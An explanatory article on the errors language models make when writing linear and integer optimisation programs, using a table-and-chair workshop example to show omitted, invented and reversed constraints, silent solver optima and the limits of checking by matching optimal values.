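# Errors in linear and integer programs written by language models

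## Linear and integer programs written by a language model

A linear program describes a planning problem mathematically. Its goal and limits are weighted sums of unknown quantities, such as the number of units of each product that a factory makes. An integer program has the same form but allows only whole numbers for those quantities. A mixed-integer linear program requires whole numbers for some of them and allows fractions for the rest. Firms use these programs to plan production, schedule staff, route vehicles and run energy systems. Software called a solver, such as the commercial product Gurobi, searches for the best plan the program allows.

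Linear and integer programs have traditionally been written by specialists in operations research, the discipline that applies mathematical models to such decisions. *OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of Gurobi's commercial users held advanced degrees. A language model can write a program from a plain description, so people without that training can use the method, but they are also less likely to notice a mistake in the mathematics. The solver offers little protection, because it receives only the program and not the description. If the program leaves out a rule or misstates a number, the solver may still return a plan that looks reasonable but solves a different problem from the one described.

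Research on the task took shape with the NL4Opt competition at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition's 1,101 linear-programming word problems and a scoring rule that compared the objective and each constraint with expert annotations. The winning entry scored 0.899 on writing the formulation. ChatGPT, which the organisers tried afterwards without training it on their data, scored 0.927, though experts checked its output by hand. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides later systems into those that rely on prompting and those trained further on optimisation problems. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple loops in which an untuned model runs and then revises its code outperformed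 four specially trained models of comparable size in tests on nine benchmarks with 2,634 problems.

### The workshop example

A workshop makes tables and chairs. Each table earns 30 and takes 3 units of wood and 2 hours of labour. Each chair earns 40 and takes 2 units of wood and 4 hours of labour. The workshop has 21 units of wood and 25 hours of labour, and a contract requires it to make at least two tables. To make any chairs, it must first set up the chair line, which costs 60. Which plan earns the most?

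Let x be the number of tables and y the number of chairs. Let z be 1 if the workshop sets up the chair line and 0 if it does not.

| Part | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise 30x + 40y − 60z | profit after the set-up cost |
| Wood | 3x + 2y ≤ 21 | units of wood |
| Labour | 2x + 4y ≤ 25 | hours of work |
| Contract | x ≥ 2 | at least two tables |
| Set-up link | y ≤ 20z | no chairs without the chair line |
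| Domains | x, y ∈ {0, 1, 2, …}; z ∈ {0, 1} | whole tables and chairs; yes or no |

Together, these make up the formulation. Its variables are the quantities to decide, and a variable's domain is the set of values it may take. Integrality is the requirement that a variable take whole-number values. A constraint is an equation or inequality that every plan has to satisfy. Its coefficients are the fixed multipliers in it, such as the 3 and the 2 in the wood constraint. The objective also has coefficients, and its sense is whether to maximise or minimise it. The feasible set is the set of plans that satisfy every constraint and domain.

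The set-up link is a big-M constraint, which uses a large constant M and a yes/no variable to switch a rule on or off. When z = 0, it becomes y ≤ 0 and rules out chairs. When z = 1, it becomes y ≤ 20. The modeller chooses the 20, which is not in the workshop's description. It only has to be large enough never to limit production, and it is, because the 21 hours of labour left after the two promised tables are enough for at most five chairs. Setting up the line and then making no chairs is also feasible, and only the cost of 60 in the objective makes that plan unattractive.

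Every program of this family fits one general form, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMIND*, write as

min { cᵀx : Ax ≤ b, xⱼ ∈ ℤ for all j ∈ I }.

In this notation, x is the list of variables, c holds their objective coefficients, the matrix A and the list b hold the coefficients and limits of the constraints, and I is the set of variables that must be whole numbers. If I is empty, the program is linear; if I contains every variable, it is an integer program; otherwise it is mixed. The workshop problem fits this form if we rewrite maximising profit as minimising its negative, the workshop's x ≥ 2 as −x ≤ −2, and the set-up link as y − 20z ≤ 0. All three variables must be whole numbers, so this is an integer program. Adding a variable for litres of varnish, which could take fractions, would make it mixed.

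The example is small enough to solve by listing the plans. The contract requires at least two tables, and there is enough wood for at most seven. Without the chair line, each table adds 30. With the line, the workshop pays the 60 however many chairs it makes, and each chair adds 40, so the best plan for a given number of tables includes as many chairs as the wood and labour allow.

| Tables (x) | Most chairs by wood | Most chairs by labour | Chairs made (y) | Profit with chair line | Profit without it |
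|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 200 | 60 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 190 | 90 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **220** | 120 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 210 | 150 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 160 | 180 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 150 | 210 |

The unique optimum is x = 4, y = 4, z = 1, with a profit of 120 + 160 − 60 = 220. Two plans tie for the next-highest profit, 210. One makes five tables and three chairs, and the other makes seven tables and has no chair line. The feasible set has 29 members, including plans that make fewer chairs than they could.

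A constraint's slack is the amount of its limit that a plan leaves unused. At the optimum the workshop uses 20 of its 21 units of wood and 24 of its 25 hours, so wood and labour each have a slack of 1. The contract has a slack of 2 and the set-up link a slack of 16. A constraint with no slack is binding, so none of the four is binding at this optimum. That could not happen in a linear program with a non-trivial objective, where the best plan always lies on the edge of the feasible set and at least one constraint or bound is binding. In the workshop, the leftover wood and labour are not enough to make another whole table or chair.

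### From the written problem to the solver's status

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route as going from a description in ordinary language to a symbolic model like the one above, and then to solver code that implements the model. The code, often in Python, declares the variables, adds the constraints and the objective, calls the solver and prints the result.

Errors can enter at every step. The problem description may omit a number or be ambiguous, and Chen and colleagues found both faults in public test problems. When a language model translates the description into symbols, it can misread a rule, for example by turning "exactly two" into "at most two" (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *OptArgus*). When it translates a correct symbolic model into code, it can drop a constraint or swap maximization and minimization. Finally, the code can print something other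 than the solution the solver found.

A coding error, in the narrow sense, is a programming fault, such as a call to a function that the solver's library does not contain, and it usually stops the run. A formulation error is a wrong variable, domain, constraint or objective in the mathematics that reaches the solver. It can come from the symbolic model or from the code, because the solver works only with what the code builds. If the code omits a constraint that the symbolic model includes, for example, that is a formulation error.

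The symbolic formulation and the code that a language model writes for a problem often disagree. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with exact logical tests on 3,034 problems, using language models of six sizes, and found that they matched in 43.2% of outputs. Some of the rest may not be contradictions, since such a test can also end undecided. A match also doesn't show that the formulation is right, because the formulation and the code can omit the same requirement. An automatic repair procedure raised the match rate to 88.2%, but repairing the code to fit the formulation does not correct a misreading of the problem text. After repair, only 40.2% of outputs had both a match and a correct answer, while another 48% had a match but an answer that differed from the reference value.

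When the code runs, the solver returns a status describing the result. In Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, "optimal" means the solver has found a best plan, within small numerical tolerances. "Infeasible" means it has proved that no plan satisfies all the constraints. "Unbounded" means there is a direction in which the objective improves without limit, which does not by itself show that a feasible plan exists. Another code covers programs that are either infeasible or unbounded. Others report that the solver stopped early, for instance at a time limit, when it may have found a usable plan but has not proved it to be the best.

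All these statuses describe only the program that the solver received, but some can still warn of an error in the formulation. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues point out that an unbounded status may mean that a constraint is missing. An optimal status gives no such warning. A formulation error is called silent when the code runs and the solver still returns a feasible solution. Such a solution satisfies the constraints of the faulty formulation but may well break a rule of the actual business.

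Studies classify errors differently. Zhou and colleagues count both crashed code and infeasible programs as "syntactic" errors and reserve "semantic" for code that runs and returns a wrong result. A misread rule that makes the program infeasible therefore counts as syntactic, although the fault is mathematical. The distinction matters for repair. On IndustryOR, originally a benchmark of 100 industrial problems, three rounds in which a language model reviewed its own failures corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors and 21.4% of the semantic ones. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few problems, but the direction is plausible because an error message or an infeasible status gives the language model a clue to the fault. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that pure coding errors make up 21–31% of all failures and that feeding solver error messages back to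 the language model addresses only that share.

### Equivalent formulations and answer matching

A correct formulation can look different from a reference model, which is a formulation that experts accept as a correct rendering of the written problem. In the workshop, 2x + 4y is always even when x and y are whole numbers, so the labour constraint 2x + 4y ≤ 25 admits the same plans as x + 2y ≤ 12. A modeller could also add the redundant constraint y ≤ 10, or introduce an auxiliary variable p, set p = 30x + 40y − 60z, and maximise p. None of these changes affects which plans are feasible or which of two plans is better.

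Zhang and colleagues turn that observation into a definition. Let F_A be the set of decisions that model A allows once auxiliary variables such as p drop out, and let ≻_A be the order in which its objective ranks them. Models A and B agree exactly when

F_A = F_B and ≻_A = ≻_B.

To test this, their program searches for a plan that either model allows and the other excludes, and for a pair of plans that the two objectives rank differently. If it proves that neither exists, the models are equivalent. A model is a relaxation of the reference model if it allows every plan the reference allows, and possibly more, and a restriction if it allows only plans the reference allows, and possibly not all of them.

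A comparison of this kind needs a reference model, but many benchmarks supply only the optimal value. The usual test is therefore answer matching, which runs the generated code and judges the formulation correct if the resulting optimal value equals the reference value. For the workshop, the reference value is 220. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to research on mathematical word problems, where a language model gives a final answer directly and nothing else needs checking. Small numerical differences are allowed; Zhou and colleagues, for example, accept a gap below 10⁻⁶.

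Answer matching is easy to run and ignores notation, so a program with x + 2y ≤ 12 in place of the original labour constraint passes. But it can reject a correct program, such as one that minimises the negative of the workshop's profit and returns −220 instead of 220. More seriously, the reference value may be wrong. Eleven experts reviewed seven benchmarks for Xiao and colleagues and found faulty problems in all of them, some because the reference answer was incorrect. The share of faulty problems ranged from at least 8.13% in the cleanest benchmark to at least 54.0% in IndustryOR. Chen and colleagues corrected three difficult benchmarks by hand, which took a team of specialists more than a month. The average accuracy of one unchanged language model then rose from 40–60% to 70–90%.

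An incorrect program can also pass a comparison of optimal values, because formulations with different feasible sets can have the same optimal value. For some language models, Li and colleagues found formulation or coding errors in as many as 31.1% of the outputs whose optimal value matched the reference.

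## When a wrong model still returns an optimum

The harm a formulation error does depends on which plans it adds to the feasible set, which it removes and how it ranks the rest. The main cases have short proofs. Suppose the problem is to maximise an objective f, such as the workshop's profit. Let F be the true feasible set, containing all plans that obey the written problem's rules, and let G be the feasible set of the language model's formulation. Call a plan workable if it is in F. Let x* be a best workable plan and x̂ the plan the solver returns. For minimisation, the same results hold with the inequalities reversed.

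### Too many plans or too few

In a relaxation, G contains F. Leaving out a constraint, setting a capacity too high, or allowing fractions where the problem needs whole numbers produces one. If the objective is right, the reported value f(x̂) is at least the true optimum f(x*), because x* is also in G and x̂ is the best plan in G.

A relaxation with the right objective returns a plan x̂ that either is optimal for the real problem or breaks a real rule. If x̂ breaks no real rule, it cannot be worth more than x*, and the previous result shows that it cannot be worth less. The lecture notes *Bounds and relaxations* give the familiar example of a modeller who ignores the whole-number requirement. If the optimum comes out whole anyway, it is also optimal for the original problem.

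A correct objective value does not prove that the plan is workable, because a plan that breaks the real rules can have the same value as x*. If the real rules contradict one another, F is empty and no plan is workable, but a relaxation that omits one of the rules may still have an optimum.

In a restriction, G lies inside F. Every plan in G is workable, so x̂ is too, and it is worth at most f(x*) because x* is the best plan in F. The loss is zero exactly when G contains at least one of the optimal plans in F. If x̂ is worth f(x*), it must be optimal, because it is also workable. If the restriction leaves G empty, the solver reports that the program is infeasible, even though the business may have many workable plans.

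### A wrong objective

If the constraints and domains are right, so that G equals F, but the formulation maximises a different objective g, the returned plan is workable but the loss has no general limit. Suppose there are two workable plans, one worth nothing and the other worth K. If g ranks the worthless plan higher, the solver returns it and the business loses K, which can be arbitrarily large.

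A limit does follow if the two objectives are close. Suppose g differs from f by at most ε on every workable plan. The solver chose x̂, so g(x̂) ≥ g(x*), and therefore

f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − ε ≥ g(x*) − ε ≥ f(x*) − 2ε.

If a program has the right constraints and its objective misvalues each feasible plan by at most ε, the plan it returns is at most 2ε worse than the best one. For example, if a workshop can make at most five chairs and a language model overstates the profit on each by 1, the program misvalues any plan by at most 5, and the workshop loses at most 10 in profit.

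Some changes to the objective are harmless. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) gives the example of converting an objective to another currency, which multiplies every plan's value by the same factor. The optimal value changes, but the best plan stays the same. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that such a rescaling always preserves the optimal decisions.

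Errors in the objective and the feasible set can also occur together. The lecture notes *Relaxations and Bounds* (2021) define a relaxation more broadly than above, requiring only that G contains F and that g is at least as large as f on every plan in F. Leaving the set-up cost out of the workshop's profit meets the condition on g. The reported value is still at least the true optimum, because g(x̂) ≥ g(x*) ≥ f(x*). But the either-or result for the plan no longer holds, since a solver that maximises g may return a workable plan worse than x*.

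### When neither set contains the other

A single reversed inequality can both add and remove plans. If the workshop's contract were written as x ≤ 2 instead of x ≥ 2, the formulation would allow plans with no tables or one table and exclude those with three or more. None of the guarantees then applies, as an example with three plans, p, q and r, shows. Suppose F contains p, worth 10, and r, worth 5, while G contains q and r.

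- If q is worth more than 5, the solver returns q, which is unworkable. The reported value can be below 10, above 10 or exactly 10.
- If q is worth less than 5, the solver returns r, which is workable but worth half as much as the best plan.

When q is worth exactly 10, the formulation passes answer matching even though it excludes the right plan and recommends a forbidden one.

### Dropping a constraint that has slack

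Dropping a constraint raises the optimal value exactly when some plan that breaks only that constraint has a higher objective value than x*, the optimum of the full model. In a linear program, this cannot happen if the constraint has slack at x*.

To see why, suppose that some plan x′ satisfies all the other constraints and is worth more than x*. Moving a small fraction λ of the way from x* towards x′ gives the plan x* + λ(x′ − x*). This plan satisfies the other constraints because linear constraints define a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. It also satisfies the dropped constraint if λ is small enough, because x* had slack there. Its value is (1 − λ)f(x*) + λf(x′), which is more than f(x*). The new plan therefore satisfies every constraint and is worth more than x*, which contradicts the choice of x* as the optimum.

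The argument also holds when several slack constraints are dropped together, because λ can be small enough for all of them. *Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus* (2012) proves the equivalent result for convex problems in general, that a constraint whose removal improves the optimum must be binding. If x* is the only optimum, the solver returns the same plan. If several plans tie, the optimal value is unchanged, but the solver may return a tied plan that violates the missing constraint.

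In a linear program, most omitted constraints may make no difference to the solution on a given set of data. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) cites a theorem that, under standard assumptions, a convex problem with n variables has at most n constraints that would change the solution if removed one at a time. In a program with two variables and 50 constraints, a language model could leave out any one of at least 48 without changing the answer.

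Integer programs lack this protection. At the workshop's optimum of four tables and four chairs, labour has a slack of one hour. If the language model omits the labour constraint, the solver returns two tables and seven chairs, which would take 32 of the 25 available hours. The proof fails because the small step may not reach a whole-number plan. One-eighth of the way from the old plan to the new one, the workshop uses exactly 25 hours and earns 227.5, but it makes 3.75 tables and 4.375 chairs. No whole-number plan lies between the two end points, so plans near the old optimum give no sign of the better one beyond the labour limit.

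The amount of slack doesn't show whether a constraint can safely be dropped either. The set-up link has a slack of 16, far more than labour, yet without it the optimal plan would include chairs but not the chair line needed to make them. The link has slack only because z must be 0 or 1. If z could be a fraction, the optimal plan would include just enough of the line to allow four chairs, and the constraint would bind. The contract has a slack of only 2, yet dropping it happens to leave the plan unchanged.

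The number of constraints that can affect the optimum also grows much faster with the number of variables when those variables must be whole numbers. *Sublinear Bounds for a Quantitative Doignon-Bell-Scarf Theorem* (2015) describes the result behind this. If a system of linear inequalities in n variables has no whole-number solution, some subsystem of at most 2ⁿ of them has none either. In the workshop example, no whole-number solution gives a profit of at least 230, so if that requirement is added to the constraints, some subsystem of at most 2³ = 8 inequalities has no whole-number solution. One of these is the profit requirement, which leaves up to seven constraints or bounds whose removal could raise the optimum, compared with three for a linear program of the same size. With ten variables, the limits are 1,023 and 10. These are worst cases, and an ordinary business problem may have far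 fewer such constraints.

### How visible an error is

Formulation and coding errors differ in how easily someone will notice them. The table ranks the possible signals from the most obvious to none.

| Signal | Who or what provides it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The software | Usually a coding error |
| Infeasible | The solver | Constraints or domains that are too strict |
| Unbounded | The solver | Missing or weak constraints, or a wrong sign or sense in the objective |
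| Visibly absurd plan | A person who knows the business | Often a missing rule or a wrong number |
| Value that differs from a known answer | A reference value or a past plan | An error in the formulation or in the known answer |
| No signal | Nobody | Nothing |

The first three appear automatically. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies all three as fatal, and its system responds by generating the program again. With the other three, the solver reports an optimal plan, so any formulation error behind them is silent. Human modellers face much the same division. *Fixing Improperly Working Models* (McCarl and Spreen, 1997) lists four bad outcomes: the solver fails, the program is infeasible, the program is unbounded, or the solver returns an "optimal" but unacceptable plan.

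An infeasible or unbounded status also narrows down the fault. If the business has at least one workable plan, an infeasible formulation must exclude it and so cannot be a relaxation. An unbounded formulation of the workshop cannot be a restriction, because the workshop has only 29 feasible plans and any objective has a maximum over them. *Model Building in Mathematical Programming* treats an unbounded status as stronger evidence of error than an infeasible one, because a correct formulation can be infeasible when the business is attempting something impossible but is very unlikely to be unbounded.

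An absurd plan, such as the textbook's example of making a product without any raw material, exposes an error only if someone recognises that it is absurd. Optimisation makes some omissions easier to spot, because the solver pushes resources to their limits and is likely to violate a physical constraint that the modeller forgot. This helps with relaxations but not with restrictions. A restriction still produces a workable plan, so a manager who checks it will find no broken rule, even though the profit could have been higher.

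A past plan can reveal this kind of loss. Suppose that the workshop made five tables and three chairs last month and earned 210. If nothing else has changed, a formulation with a reported optimum of 200 must be wrong, because it either excludes last month's plan or assigns it the wrong profit. To find out which, Gurobi recommends fixing every variable at its value in the known plan and solving again. If the result is infeasible, the solver can identify a small set of conflicting constraints. If it is feasible but has a profit other than 210, the objective is suspect. Comparing the optimum with last month's profit is much less effective at catching relaxations. A formulation with a reported profit of 280 would pass, because the workshop hoped to earn more than it did last month.

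The share of errors that produce no warning varies greatly with the problems. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) tested 11 language models on the same 561 tasks, for 6,171 attempts. The solver reported an optimal status for 4,602 programs, of which 338, or 7.3%, had the wrong value. The other 1,569 attempts ended without an optimal status, so about four in five of the detected failures came with some warning. On harder retail problems with many interacting constraints, Lian and colleagues found that most failures came without warning. In their most extreme result, 91.1% of programs returned a feasible solution but only 0.5% were correct.

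Some wrong programs return the right value by luck, so counting wrong values misses them. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) reports four such cases among the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. In one, the bandwidth of network links depended on direction, but the language model gave both directions the same bandwidth. The altered links did not affect the best route, so the program still returned the correct bandwidth of 84.

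### Why the solver cannot detect more

Without x ≥ 2, the workshop program is wrong for the workshop described earlier, but it would be correct for a second workshop that has no contract and is otherwise the same. The solver receives the same program in both cases and returns the same status, plan and value, so examining the output cannot reveal which workshop the program was meant for. The developers of JuMP, a modelling library for the Julia programming language, warn that when a result is incorrect, the solver "gives no hints that there is a problem."

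Any better check needs information from outside the program. In *EquivaMap*, Zhai, Lawless and colleagues (2025) translate the returned plan into the variables of a reference model, then check that it is feasible there and reaches the optimal value. This catches both unworkable and suboptimal plans. It also accepts a rescaled objective, which answer matching would reject. But a firm with a new problem has no reference model, so it can't use this check.

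The problem description can supply some of the missing information. For instance, if it gives 21 units of wood as a capacity, raising that number can only add feasible plans, so by the relaxation result the best profit cannot fall. Li and Hai build tests from relations like this. They change a number, solve the model again and check whether the best value changes in a way that fits the number's role in the description. If that role was identified correctly, a failed test proves that the formulation does not use the number in that role. Passing every test does not prove the formulation correct, because the tests cannot expose a constraint error that does not affect the best value on the altered data.

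Lian and colleagues use a looser version that cuts a capacity almost to zero and flags a possible missing constraint if the optimal value moves by less than 5%. Li and Hai object that a correct constraint can also fail this test if it has slack. When they re-implemented the method, it flagged 54.9% of the correct models in their tests, while their own method flagged none. These figures come from Li and Hai's comparison of their own method with a rival, but their objection doesn't depend on them because it follows from the slack result.

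### Errors that depend on the data

Firms often reuse a formulation with new prices, orders and capacities. Li and Hai therefore treat a problem description as a family of problems, one for each set of numbers, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ORGEval* that a model must be correct for every set of data. The guarantees above cover only one set of numbers, because F, G and the slack at x* depend on those numbers, so an error that is harmless now may matter when the data change.

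At today's prices, the workshop makes four tables whether or not the program includes the contract. If the profit on a chair rises from 40 to 70, the best plan that honours the contract makes two tables and five chairs and earns 350. Without the contract, the program returns a plan for six chairs and no tables, with a reported profit of 360. The only change to the faulty program is one correctly updated price. The solver still reports an optimal plan, and the higher profit looks like an improvement.

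In a linear program, a constraint's slack is how far its limit can fall before leaving the constraint out gives a wrong answer. *Model Building in Mathematical Programming* includes a factory with 192 hours of drilling capacity, of which the optimal plan uses 177.6, so the slack is 14.4 hours. If everything else stays the same, a program without the drilling constraint gives the right answer as long as the real capacity is at least 177.6 hours. Below that, its plan needs more drilling than the factory can do.

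The objective can hide errors in the same way. Li and colleagues point out that a formulation can omit an objective term that is zero on the tested data. For example, a late-delivery penalty has no effect on the optimal value when every order can arrive on time at no extra cost. If a language model leaves the penalty out, its formulation will still pass answer matching on such data, but the omission will matter once tight capacity forces a choice about which orders to delay.

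## Errors in the constraints

A language model can leave a constraint out, invent one, or write one that differs from the rule in the text. *ORThought* (2025), a study of logistics problems, uses this division and reports that miswritten constraints were more common than missing or invented ones. *OPT-Engine* (2026) varied textbook problems such as packing a knapsack and found that more complicated wording and altered objectives had little effect on accuracy, but adding even a simple constraint reduced it sharply. According to the study, this is because language models rely on familiar textbook formulations and handle unfamiliar combinations of rules less well.

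The examples below alter parts of the workshop program and leave the rest unchanged. The correct answer is four tables and four chairs, with a profit of 220.

### Omitted constraints

Omitting a constraint always relaxes the problem, but the effect depends on which constraint is missing. Without the labour constraint, the solver returns the 32-hour plan described earlier, two tables and seven chairs, and reports a profit of 280. Without the wood constraint, it returns twelve tables and no chairs, with a profit of 360, but this plan needs 36 units of wood and only 21 are available. If the program prints only the quantities and the profit, a reader has to add up the hours or the wood to notice the error.

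If both constraints are missing, nothing limits the number of tables, and the solver reports that the program is unbounded. Either constraint alone keeps production finite, so the solver gives no warning when only one is missing. In a larger program, where several resources limit every product, a language model could omit many capacity constraints before the solver reported that the program was unbounded.

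As shown earlier, omitting the contract is harmless at today's prices but not when the profit on a chair rises to 70. The threshold is a chair profit of 60, where three plans earn the same amount: the original one, two tables with five chairs, and six chairs with no tables. Below 60 the omission is harmless, and above it every plan the solver returns breaks the contract. Li and colleagues count such an omission as an error even when the optimal value matches the reference.

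A program may lack the constraint that links a yes/no decision to the activity it permits. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse program without this link, in which closed warehouses ship goods.

Newer language models still omit constraints, as earlier ones did. Udell (2024), in *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, listed ignored constraints among the subtle errors that can remain even when the code runs. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lists omitted capacity and flow constraints among the typical failures.

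### Missing balances and starting conditions

Many problems need conservation constraints, also called balance constraints, which ensure that anything leaving a place first arrived there or was made there. Problem descriptions seldom state these constraints because readers take them for granted.

Liu and colleagues give an example with nine reservoirs joined by canals of known capacity. The task is to send as much water as possible from the first reservoir to the last. GPT-4o-mini wrote a program that limited the flow in each canal but did not require the water entering an intermediate reservoir to equal the water leaving it. The solution filled every canal to capacity.

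Suppose two canals run in a row, and the first can carry 10 units a day but the second only 4. At most 4 units can reach the end, but the objective counts the water leaving the first reservoir. Without the balance constraint, the solver therefore reports an optimum of 10, with 6 units unaccounted for between the canals. Applying the constraint to the first reservoir as well would also be an error, because no canal feeds that reservoir and the largest possible flow would be zero.

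GPT-4o-mini omitted the flow balance constraint when given only the problem description. When Liu and colleagues asked it to identify the type of problem first, it named the maximum flow problem and included the constraint in its formulation.

Stock needs the same accounting over time. If sₜ is the stock at the end of week t, qₜ the amount made that week and dₜ the amount used, then

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + qₜ − dₜ.

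If a formulation omits the inventory balance equation, each week's stock is not tied to the previous week's, so a solution can include goods that were never produced or bought. A formulation that includes the equation for every week still needs an initial condition to fix the starting stock.

For example, a paint shop uses 10 litres in each of two weeks. It starts with 5 litres and can store up to 12. Making a litre costs 3, and each litre left at the end of a week costs 1. The cheapest plan makes 5 litres in the first week and 10 in the second, at a cost of 45. If the formulation omits the constraint that the shop starts with 5 litres, the solver treats the starting stock as a decision variable and sets it to 12. The resulting plan makes nothing in the first week and 8 litres in the second, at a reported cost of 26. A shop that followed this plan would run out of paint halfway through the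 first week.

A missing condition at the end of the period is harder to notice. Suppose the paint shop must finish with 5 litres in store, which raises the true minimum cost to 65. If the program omits that requirement, the solver returns the earlier plan at a cost of 45. The shop can carry out this plan and seems to save 20, but it starts the third week with no paint in store.

Routing problems have a similar gap. A van that visits every customer once must arrive at and leave each customer exactly once, but Li and colleagues point out that these conditions do not guarantee a single tour. With six customers, a plan can meet both conditions by sending the van from the depot to three customers and back, while the other three form a separate loop that the van never reaches.

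### Rules left implicit in the text

Some rules are missing from the formulation because they are missing from the description. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, give an example in which a manufacturer makes x motors and assembles y machines, each of which needs one motor. The faulty formulation contains only two capacity limits:

maximise 2x + 5y, subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10, x + y ≤ 4, with x and y whole and non-negative.

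Without the constraint y ≤ x, the solver returns x = 0 and y = 3, a plan for three machines and no motors, with a value of 15. Someone who knows the factory would change the plan to two motors and two machines, which has a value of 14 and is the best plan when the formulation includes the constraint.

The correction shows that something was missing, but not what it was. Adding the rule y ≤ x makes the corrected plan optimal, but so does limiting the number of machines to two (y ≤ 2), or keeping the original constraints and changing the objective to 3x + 4y. Choosing the first explanation over the others requires understanding what motors and machines are.

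Bouscary and colleagues built a system that combines the two kinds of information. A language model proposes rules that make sense for the business, and optimisation fits the numbers in those rules to a record of past plans and the users' corrections. The system recovered a formulation equivalent to the intended one in 78.9% of 38 constructed scenarios, compared with 60.5% for the best competing method. The method assumes that the corrected plans are optimal, but real planners may correct a plan just enough to make it work. Only some of the experiments drop that assumption.

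Whether an unstated rule belongs in the formulation is partly a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues count "default business rules" as part of a correct model, such as the rule that an aircrew's series of flights should begin and end at its home base. They also include physical limits. If automated vehicles run on tracks, for instance, a program that lets them move between any two points may plan journeys along tracks that do not exist. Few people would dispute that limit, but an airline might allow crews to finish elsewhere and stay overnight. A language model can leave out a rule that applies, which produces a relaxation of the real problem, or add a constraint that the user did not ask for.

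### Invented constraints

Suppose a language model adds a constraint to the workshop problem that there must be at least twice as many tables as chairs, x ≥ 2y. The solver then returns seven tables and no chairs, with a profit of 210. This plan satisfies the wood, labour and contract constraints but earns 10 less than the best plan without the added constraint.

A less restrictive invented constraint may have no effect at first. If it only requires at least as many tables as chairs, the original plan satisfies it and the solver still returns a profit of 220. If the profit on a chair then rises to 70, the constraint excludes the best plan, two tables and five chairs, and the solver returns four of each, for a profit of 340 instead of 350.

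An invented constraint produces a warning only if it excludes every plan. The workshop can make at most eight pieces of furniture, so an invented minimum of ten would make the program infeasible. Whether the same constraint produces a warning can depend on the data. Li and colleagues describe a formulation that makes each customer buy from a single warehouse, although the business allows split deliveries. If a customer needs 10 units and the only two warehouses hold 6 each, the program is infeasible. If each holds 12, the solver returns a workable plan that may cost more than necessary.

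Software defaults can add constraints too. In gurobipy, the Python interface to Gurobi, a new variable has a lower bound of zero unless the code sets a different one. *DualSchool* (2025), which tested language models on optimisation exercises, found that they sometimes failed to change this default when a variable had to satisfy x ≤ 0. Only x ≤ 0 appeared in the code, but the default x ≥ 0 still applied, so x could only be zero.

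An invented term can loosen an otherwise correct constraint. *OptiLoop* (2026) gives an example from inventory planning, in which the generated program calculated stock as the previous stock plus production plus procurement, minus shipments. Production should not have been a separate variable, and including it gave the program a second source of goods. The program ran and had feasible solutions, and the variable looked reasonable because the description mentioned making products. The error became apparent when a higher purchase-order target increased the reported benefit, which made no economic sense. The corrected program removed the variable and applied the production cost to the goods actually supplied.

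### Reversed inequalities

A reversed inequality turns a minimum into a maximum or vice versa. If the workshop's contract for at least two tables is written as x ≤ 2, the solver returns two tables and five chairs, with a profit of 200. This plan is workable because two tables also satisfy the real contract, but it earns 20 less than the best plan. If the profit per chair were 70, the same program would return six chairs and no tables, which would break the contract.

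Reversing a resource limit often has the same result as leaving it out. Suppose the labour constraint becomes 2x + 4y ≥ 25, so that the workshop must use at least 25 hours. The best plan without any labour constraint takes 32 hours, so it also satisfies the reversed constraint. It remains optimal because adding a constraint can't make a better plan available. The solver again reports two tables, seven chairs and a profit of 280. Unlike the omission, though, the reversal excludes every workable plan. Whole tables and chairs always take an even number of hours, so every plan it allows takes at least 26 hours, which is more than the workshop has.

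Reversing a requirement in a cost problem is easy to notice. If customers must receive at least 5 units but the constraint is written as at most 5, the cheapest plan delivers nothing, at zero cost. Swapping the two ends of a range is even easier to notice. If a machine's load must be between 20 and 50 but the program requires it to be at least 50 and at most 20, no load satisfies both constraints, and the solver reports that the program is infeasible.

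### Equalities and inequalities confused

An equality constraint sets both a minimum and a maximum. Writing it as an inequality drops one of these limits and relaxes the problem, which may be harmless if the objective already keeps the solution within the missing limit.

Suppose a depot must deliver exactly 5 units to each of two customers. Delivery costs 1 per unit to the near customer and 3 per unit to the far one, so the correct plan costs 20. If the formulation instead requires at least 5 units per customer, the solver still delivers 5 to each, because any extra unit would add to the cost. But if the formulation allows at most 5, the solver delivers nothing, because that plan costs 0.

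The argument for "at least" holds only if every extra unit costs something and no other constraint requires extra units. If the near customer pays 2 for each unit delivered, an extra unit earns more than it costs, so the solver sends as many as it can. Suppose instead that there is no such payment but the depot must clear 12 units from its shelves. The real problem has no solution, because the two orders add up to 10. With "at least", the solver sends 7 units to the near customer and 5 to the far one at a cost of 22, which hides a conflict that the business needs to resolve.

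Li and colleagues use the example of a flight that needs exactly one captain. If the formulation requires at least one and each assignment has a cost, the solver normally assigns only one. If captains are paid a fixed salary and the program gives their assignments no cost, a plan with two captains can be just as good as a plan with one.

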